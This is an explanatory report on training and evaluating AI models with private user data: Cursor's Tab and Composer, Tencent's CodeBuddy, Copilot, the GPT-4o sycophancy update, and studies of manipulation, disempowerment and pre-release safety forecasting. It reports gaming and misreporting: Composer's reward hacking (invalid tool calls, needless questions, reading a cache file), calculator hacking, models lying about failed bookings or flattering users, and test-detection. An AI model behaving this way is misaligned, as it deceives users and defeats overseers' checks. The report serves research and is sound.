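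The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of about 30% for a similar product from JetBrains, another maker of programming tools. If Tab had started at that rate, programmers would have accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and programmers would accept about 30 and reject 49.

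Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from showing fewer bad suggestions. That makes the editor less distracting, but it is not evidence that the suggestions programmers accept became more useful. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they assigned users at random or how large the margin of error is. Acceptance is also a hasty judgement, since developers in research cited by *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* often accepted a snippet and put off checking it.

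### Composer and real-time training

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Cursor uses live traffic because users are much harder to simulate than computers.

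In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The post gives no starting rates, number of users or margin of error. Response time also fell by 10.3%, and people may complain less when they wait less, so speed could explain some of the drop in follow-ups.

These are better signals than pressing a key, because the user has usually had time to read the edit and perhaps run it. They still left room for reward hacking. Composer makes tool calls, which are instructions to programs that read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. A discarded example could not earn a negative reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

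The other hack was to ask unnecessary questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor had deliberately built the same incentive into Tab, which earned zero for showing nothing. That suits a tool that interrupts people while they type, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants the bug fixed. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop in monitoring and changed the reward.

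Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks easier to catch, because cheating annoys real users who are trying to get work done, whereas in a simulation it only raises the model's score. This is true only if the reward reflects that annoyance. The reward did not count broken tool calls, even though no user wanted them. Cursor found the decline in edits by monitoring an additional measure, and a company without such monitoring could have trained on the faulty reward for much longer.

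### How much of Composer came from live users

Cursor's next model, Composer 2, makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of live feedback from that of other training. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on code, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. On CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The report credits the increase over Kimi K2.5 to the two training stages and does not attribute any of it to live feedback.

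Composer's overall improvement can't be divided between a 25-point gain on a benchmark and a 2% change in user behaviour, because the two are in different units. But Cursor describes simulated training as the main source of the model's capability, and live training as a way to adjust its behaviour afterwards. The gain over Kimi was largest on Cursor's own tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of programming problems, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi scored 65.1 in Cursor's set-up and 73.0 in Moonshot's, so most of the difference on that benchmark may come from the software around the model.

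Private information about users may still have helped with the simulated part. Cursor chose training tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product, which it can presumably see in its logs. CursorBench is based on real sessions from Cursor's own engineers, and its requests are short but require large changes. The median request has 390 characters and requires changes to 181 lines of code. In public benchmarks, the median description has 1,185 to 3,055 characters, and the two SWE-bench sets require changes to only 7 to 10 lines. Because the sessions came from its own engineers, a company with few customers could have collected them too.

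Composer 2.5, from May 2026, also started from Kimi K2.5 but relied even more on generated material. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor also used self-distillation similar to what Kleine Buening and colleagues applied to WildChat, but with short hints constructed for training instead of users' follow-ups. For example, when the model called a tool that did not exist, the hint listed the available tools.

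Reward hacking also appeared without live users. In one synthetic task, Composer had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a program, and it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, both leading competitors at the time. Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, now lists Grok under its models.

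### Learning from the code that users keep

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained the code-completion model in its CodeBuddy product on programmers' finished code rather than their clicks. For each completion request, the system records the text just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on, it treats whatever code is between those two points as the correct answer, whether the programmer accepted, changed or ignored the suggestion. A language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe examples. The completion model then learns to imitate the remaining examples.

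This method provides more information per interaction than a heart or an accepted suggestion, because the programmer supplies the right answer as well as rejecting the wrong one. It also needs little data. The main training set had 50,000 examples. More than 10,000 daily users made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day, so the training set was equivalent to less than 2% of one day's requests, though Tencent must have examined many more to find suitable examples.

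Over five months, the acceptance rate among the company's own programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. For outside customers, it was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with the new one. CodeBuddy's share of all the code those customers wrote also rose, from 36.1% to 40.6%, which suggests that the new model did more than hold back weak suggestions.

These are the largest gains from user data in any of the live tests, but the comparison is loose. The internal figures track a product that Tencent was improving month by month. The earlier model was trained on conventional human-written data, and the paper does not report its amount or cost. Two steps of the process also relied on other language models, which could have contributed to the gain. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code programmers leave behind is sometimes a temporary workaround.

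In a smaller experiment on Python, a score for similarity to reference code generally rose as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. This range, less than sevenfold, is too narrow to support Dong and colleagues' view that there is no sign of a limit and that such data is a "strategic moat" for companies with deployed products. Even if the trend continues, a company can collect such data by recording its own employees at work. GitHub trained the first successful version of its next-edit model on editing sessions from internal volunteers, and found that a small set of good edits worked better than a larger, less curated set.

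### Clicks as a check on a model judge

The most recent test, from November 2026, used programmers' clicks less directly. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft trained a new model for the suggestions in Copilot, its coding assistant. The company had records of which suggestions programmers accepted or dismissed, but simple rules based on these outcomes selected weak edits as training examples and threw out useful ones. Microsoft therefore had a language model judge the edits and used the records to calibrate the judge. Over 24 rounds, an AI agent compared the judge's verdicts with what programmers had done and revised the judge's instructions. On the same examples, the judge's false negatives fell by 8.4% and its false positives by 1.1%.

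Microsoft tested the new model against the two models it was meant to replace. On its own, the new model increased dismissed suggestions by 12.2% and reduced the number of characters that programmers accepted and kept for 30 seconds by 13.3%. Combined with four changes to the editor software, it reduced dismissals by 10.1%, and the loss of kept characters was no longer statistically significant. One of these changes stopped an ignored suggestion from reappearing in another form. That change alone cut dismissals by 22.4% when the model stayed the same.

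Dismissals evidently depend on the whole product as well as on the quality of the model, so a company that trained directly on them might penalize a model for good suggestions that the editor showed at a bad moment. The 10.1% reduction is uncertain because it is not significant after a correction for the 12 outcomes Microsoft measured, and because the company tried ten candidates in this phase, which makes a lucky result more likely. Of the 25 active users of the new version who replied to a survey, 22 noticed no difference in quality.

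Microsoft also had much more trouble than Meta predicting live results. Across 20 candidate models, none of the reported correlations between its offline benchmarks and users' behaviour was significant after correction. Models with a higher ratio of acceptances to rejections from the judge tended to get fewer dismissals, with a rank correlation of −0.71 in the first phase of the project and −0.45 in the second. Meta had an easier task because it was predicting the same reaction its classifier had learned from.

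### How closely each signal follows the user's goal

| Product | Signal | When the user gives it | How it can improve without helping the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta AI | A heart on a message | On reading the answer, often at the end of a chat | Warmer tone, unnecessary goodbyes |
| Cursor Tab | Accepting a suggestion | Usually within seconds | Code that looks right but has a fault |
| Cursor Composer | An edit that stays, no complaint afterwards | Usually within an hour | Questions in place of risky edits |

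Of these signals, Composer's best reflect what the user wants. A programmer who keeps a bad edit will probably have to deal with the consequences, while a misplaced heart has none for the user. Accepting a suggestion falls in between, because the programmer can delete it a moment later. Even code that programmers keep may contain a security flaw that nobody notices, so keeping it is stronger evidence that the code is useful than that it is safe.

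The reported gains run in the opposite order. Hearts rose by 28%, Tab's acceptance rate by 28% with almost no change in the number of accepted suggestions, and the persistence of Composer's edits by 2.28%. The comparison is loose because the percentages have different baselines and the models had different amounts of room to improve. But the pattern is consistent with a signal being easier to raise when it has less to do with the user's goal.

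Programming also suits live feedback unusually well, because users keep working with the result and their editor records what they do with it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to approach an argument with a friend may find out weeks later that the advice was bad, and the company's logs will contain only a thank-you. Developers can also test much of their code automatically, as Cursor did in its simulations. The best live evidence for user data therefore comes from a field that has good substitutes for it. Substitutes are hardest to find for the kind of conversation that produced the weakest signal, the heart.

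## User approval as a training target and user conversations as evidence of harm

Private user data can make a model less safe or help a developer make it safer, depending on how the developer uses it. A model trained to win approval may learn to flatter or mislead people. In a mild case of this, Meta found that training on heart reactions slightly raised safety violations. But a developer can also search user conversations for signs of harm and find problems that its own tests missed.

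### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

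An invented example shows how this can happen when the primary reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.66. If the two rewards have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. OpenAI's account does not give the actual weights.

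OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, and the update had been trained partly to improve thumbs ratings.

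The thumbs reward is a plausible cause, but OpenAI has not isolated its effect and reported no comparison with a version trained without it. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company described its explanation as an early assessment. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, blaming too much attention to short-term feedback. User data also helped end the episode, since OpenAI recognized the problem within two days by monitoring early use and feedback.

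### Training on users who can be manipulated

A few months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how badly training on approval could go wrong. They used simulated users, because repeatedly releasing such models to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Language models played the users and rated the answers.

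In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model and trained it on those that users had rated especially well or badly. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method similar to DPO. It learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
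| Therapy | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage it, including drug use and violence |
| Booking a trip | Appearing to complete a booking when the booking tool had failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant short-term experience after making the harmful choice | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

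The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

In these runs, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy setting, the researchers also tried a more realistic mix of mostly independent users and a few who were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the users' descriptions did not call them gullible.

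The average reward shows why a large majority of sensible users offers little protection:

average reward = 0.98 × (reward from most users) + 0.02 × (reward from manipulable users)

If the model had to treat all users alike, the majority's ratings would outweigh those of the manipulable minority. But it can use clues in the conversation to tell the two groups apart, so it can get higher ratings from manipulable users without getting lower ratings from the rest. If the manipulable group were smaller, the model would mainly have fewer examples to learn from, and a company with millions of users would still have plenty.

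Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in public safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

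Public sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks also missed much of the problem. Scores often hardly changed, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were manipulable. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before it answered, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The main weakness is that the researchers designed the ratings that the model exploited. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed their harmful choices and rated the chatbot higher as a result. They also did not measure what share of real users would reward such answers. It seems plausible that a small share would, which is all their argument requires, but the study demonstrates a risk without estimating how common it is.

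Simulated users also react differently from people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. In real conversations, sycophancy on either side tended to increase it on the other. But when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so on its next turn. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how much users flatter a model at the start and understate how long a conversation can drift.

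### How strongly real ratings favour agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that evaluations have mostly shown where models are sycophantic without identifying a cause. If people's ratings generally reward flattery, all human preference data has this problem, and a developer can't avoid it by using paid annotators instead of users.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested this on three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They had a model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a sample of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

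| Kind of claim by the user | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena visitors | Community Alignment annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless, because people should prefer an answer that agrees with a true statement. The last row is more worrying for user data. When a user's moral claim was wrong, Arena visitors clearly favoured answers that endorsed it. Annotators recruited for Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to capture diverse values, slightly favoured answers that didn't. Arena visitors' preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points on trivial matters to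 16.3 on serious ones, while among Anthropic's crowdworkers it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

Of these groups, Arena visitors are the most like a chatbot's own users, because they ask their own questions. But the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and models. The two answers in an Arena comparison usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways.

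Ratings of a commercial chatbot show a similar bias. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't their own, or decisions that went against their values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held across subjects. The researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so the result doesn't prove that users liked the risky part.

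Anthropic's reward model appears to be less biased than these raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues took 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. Selecting answers this way did not much change how often they were disempowering.

Replacing users with a model judge does not fully prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 appealing values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model with judges told either to emphasize these values or to play them down. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question had a larger effect, raising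 inappropriate agreement by 7 points. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, and it means a company can introduce sycophancy without training on ratings.

### Ratings given after the outcome

People may like advice when they read it but regret it once they have acted on it, so a company could ask for ratings later instead of relying on an immediate thumbs up or down. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version without the wait, in which a language model predicts the outcome and the evaluator sees the prediction before rating the answer.

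In their main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the shopper can't. The result is −1 if the shopper buys a product without the feature and 0 if they buy nothing. If they buy a suitable product, the result is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. For example, if the cheapest suitable television costs $400 and the shopper pays $500 for another suitable one, the result is 0.8.

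A shopper's immediate rating depends on what they believe, and the chatbot can change that belief by lying. Suppose a television is worth 1 to the shopper if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If the shopper thinks there is a 20% chance that it has 8K, the expected value of buying it is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot falsely says it does and raises the shopper's confidence to 90%, the expected value becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although the actual value is −1. Lying wouldn't increase the chatbot's reward if the reward were based on an outcome predicted from the television's actual features. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect prediction removes the incentive to lie, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

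Researchers had a larger model play a shopper and rate conversations. They trained one Llama model on ratings it gave immediately and another on ratings it gave after seeing the predicted outcome. Then 200 people recruited online each tried one of the two Llama models.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
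| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before the people learned what they had bought, they were almost equally satisfied with the chatbot that helped them and the one that misled them, so an A/B test based on immediate approval would have found no meaningful difference between the two. The chatbot that helped them also became more truthful on other subjects, but its score on a sycophancy test improved only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667, where lower is better.

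Shopping for a product with a particular feature is an unusually favourable test because the outcome is clear and immediate. The researchers also assigned participants their requirements and showed them pre-generated answers from the two chatbots. Many outcomes of a conversation about a marriage or an illness are much harder to predict, and few leave a record like the edits that Cursor tracks.

The ratings of Claude suggest when it would help to wait before asking users for feedback. Users gave many fewer thumbs-up than average to conversations in which they had acted on Claude's advice and come to regret it, but their ratings were higher than average when they had come to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues identified many of the harmful actions by the regret that users expressed, which partly explains the low ratings for those conversations. The high ratings for false beliefs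 are more informative. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended, so asking them a month later would help only if something had changed their minds.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it reported no test of such a signal in its fuller account a few days later. Ratings collected after users can see the result of advice seem like a real improvement. They help less with flattery that users never recognize, which developers have to look for in the conversations themselves.

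### Measuring harm in private conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often users showed signs of serious distress or dependence. OpenAI also updated the model and reported how its answers had changed.

| Sign in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages | Reduction in poor answers in live use | Score on difficult test cases |
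| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77% → 91% |
| Unusual emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 50% → 97% |

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.15% of 800 million is about 1.2 million people. A laboratory test can show whether a model responds badly to someone in crisis, but it can't show how many users may be in crisis each week.

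The estimates are uncertain, mainly because the conversations are so rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains signs of psychosis, and a hypothetical detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one ordinary message in 1,000. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about 8% of the flagged messages would contain signs of psychosis. OpenAI warns of this problem but doesn't publish its detector's error rates or the number of conversations it examined. It reports the relative fall in poor answers, but not how common they were to begin with.

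The test scores in the last column don't reflect typical performance, because OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its models had handled badly. Models also did the scoring. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. The automated scores suggest a larger improvement, but they compare the new model with a different earlier model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

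User conversations helped OpenAI find the problem and estimate its size, while more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses and advised on what a good reply should contain. OpenAI later added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so approval ratings from those chats would have given OpenAI no reason to add them.

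In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Clio, a system that lets researchers study conversations without reading them. A small Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest for each kind of risk, from "none" to "severe", and described what had happened. The system then grouped similar descriptions and summarized each group without quoting any user.

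A severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. In 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample), there was evidence that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% (roughly 270), there was evidence that they had acted against their values. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and occurred in under 1% of those about software.

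In the descriptions, false beliefs usually came from the user and rarely from Claude. Claude confirmed them, sometimes in capital letters, and the user built on the confirmation. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, users in one group of conversations came to see technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy. In another group, people sent romantic partners or relatives messages written by Claude, then regretted it almost at once. A test with a single question and answer would miss most of this.

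The rates are less precise than the sample size suggests. Sharma and colleagues report that the larger model came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The first filter also missed about 10% of the relevant conversations. Because the researchers studied each conversation separately, they missed people who followed bad advice and never mentioned it again, so they consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound.

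They also found that disempowerment risks became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the people who left ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, users submit fewer complaints about them, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones.

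Users' reactions can also help find failures that nobody has thought to define. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether ChatGPT was to blame. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. In another, it promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and kept the user waiting for hours.

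OpenAI uses mood here to decide which conversations to examine, not as a reward. This avoids giving the model an incentive to cheer users up by any means, but a search for unhappy users will still miss people who are pleased with a harmful answer, such as the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and gave high ratings. Anthropic looks for particular harms regardless of the user's reaction. This can find such cases, but only for harms that somebody has already defined, so a company would do well to use both approaches.

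### Testing a new model on old conversations

Private conversations can also help a developer anticipate a model's failures before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to do this. The team includes Williams and Carroll from the manipulation study, who are now at OpenAI. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model checks these answers for known and unfamiliar problems. The researchers use the share of bad answers as a forecast and compare it with real use after release.

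They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they made forecasts for 20 kinds of failure before looking at what had happened in live use, but they had adjusted the method after the model's release.

The forecasts were best at predicting large changes. In 13 cases involving disallowed content, the failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail, were right in seven. Prompts selected this way can show whether a model still makes an old mistake, but not how often ordinary users will run into it.

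The method did much less well against a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the method came closer than this forecast to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average accuracy was no better. Many rates had barely changed, so there was little to predict. Of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was closer in eight.

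The model also has difficulty distinguishing the simulation from real use, which matters because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests, it said yes for at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests, but for only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, which is called calculator hacking. The simulation, applied to that model in hindsight, would have found this behavior before release. For GPT-5.4, however, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the live one, and they may be able to fix those differences.

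A more basic problem is that even large samples usually miss very rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1.3 million has only about a 12% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore still considers conventional tests better for rare but severe risks. Old conversations also can't show how people will use a feature that didn't exist at the time.

### WildChat as a substitute

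OpenAI has compared WildChat with its private data for forecasting failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. Forecasts from recent private conversations were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, and those from WildChat by a factor of 2.44. If a failure occurred 10 times per 100,000 answers, a forecast with the average error would be about 6 or 18 using private data, and about 4 or 24 using WildChat. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

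This is a surprisingly good result for conversations that were two to three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) made a wider comparison of five models and found that WildChat prompts even elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in live use. The model's tendencies evidently mattered more than the age of the prompts. Still, 95% of the forecasts were accurate only to within a factor of about 11, so some of the predicted rates were far off.

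WildChat was much worse at predicting the six categories of failure that involve tools or long tasks, such as lying about a tool or misreporting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors in these categories were about 37 times those in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. WildChat is therefore also poorly suited to finding delusions that build over dozens of exchanges.

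Outside researchers also can't see a model's private reasoning, which can reveal an intention to deceive. Hiding this reasoning from the model that judged the answers increased the average error for these kinds of failure only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the increase was much larger for cases where a model concealed its uncertainty.

The comparison probably makes public data look more useful than it is, for two reasons. OpenAI's researchers already had a list of failures to look for, including calculator hacking, whereas an outsider would have had to discover them. WildChat also consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may suit OpenAI's newer models better than other companies' models. Without OpenAI's private figures, outsiders couldn't have known how far to trust WildChat. They now have somewhat more reason to trust it, and Sheahan and Carroll have used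 it to compare 15 models from four companies.

### Which use is harder to replace

For safety, approval ratings seem fairly easy to replace. A developer can instead use better-instructed annotators, written principles or predicted outcomes. The chatbot trained on predicted outcomes served people better than the one trained on their immediate reactions. Each of these alternatives can introduce its own faults, but none requires a large private store of ratings.

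Conversations used to find failures are harder to replace, though less so for ordinary chat, where WildChat's average error was only about 40% larger than that of recent private data. Private logs have a much clearer advantage for tool use, long conversations and problems that require counting affected users. Most people in WildChat appear only once, so nobody could use it to estimate how many regular users are becoming dependent on a chatbot.

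Companies can share some of this advantage without sharing conversations. A small developer can read OpenAI's account of the failures it found and ask clinicians to write tests for them. It can also reuse the prompts and definitions that Anthropic published with its study. But the published rates describe other companies' models and customers, so a developer still needs its own users' conversations to fully establish whether its model feeds delusions, and how often.

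The amount of data also matters differently for training on user approval and for finding failures. In the scaling studies, each tenfold increase in preference data brought about the same improvement as the one before, or less. When a developer is looking for failures, ten times as many conversations let it detect problems that are ten times rarer. A sample of 100,000 conversations, which a modest product can supply, has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs three times in 100,000. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million, the same chance requires about 30 million conversations and a detector accurate enough to pick out the few real cases among the false alarms.

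## Comparisons between developers with more and less user data

If private user data made a large difference to alignment, the companies with the most of it should usually have the best-behaved models. Comparing companies is a weak test because they also differ in almost everything else that affects a model. How they use their data is easier to interpret, since they know its value better than outsiders do and have to pay for any other data they need.

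### Paying people to grade users' conversations

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticize the answers, in a program codenamed Project Lily, according to Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media. Internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames, but they do see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

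OpenAI pays contractors to grade these conversations even though it already holds the users' ratings, corrections and choices between answers, which suggests that those reactions aren't a good enough guide to quality. They can even favor sycophantic answers, as the GPT-4o update showed, so the contractors apply a standard that users don't. But OpenAI evidently thinks its own users' requests are worth having, since it could have asked contractors to invent prompts or given them public ones. It divided the work in much the same way for InstructGPT, with users supplying prompts and contractors judging the answers.

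Reviewers can read only a tiny part of what users write. If 500 contractors each graded 50 answers a day (invented figures), they would grade 25,000 a day in total, or one for every 36,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users. The number of reviewers would then limit how many answers could be graded, so a log ten times larger would hardly help, though a steady supply of new requests still would. At one answer per conversation, the same contractors would finish the 247,830 distinct English conversations left in the newer part of WildChat in about ten days.

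The judgement also has to be human, at least for this work. Several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). OpenAI can run a model judge itself, so it gains nothing by paying a person to pass on a model's opinion. Open recipes get most of their preference labels from models. OpenAI could easily do the same, but it still buys some labels from people.

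### Which conversations companies may train on

A company can't train on everything it stores. The table gives the current rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | May train on ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro chats unless the user opts out | No training by default on Business, Enterprise, Edu or API data |
| Anthropic | May train on Claude Free, Pro and Max chats and coding sessions if the user's setting allows it | The consumer rule does not cover Claude for Work, Government or Education, or the API |
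| Google | May train on Gemini chats while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | No use of Workspace data to train models that power systems outside Workspace, without permission |

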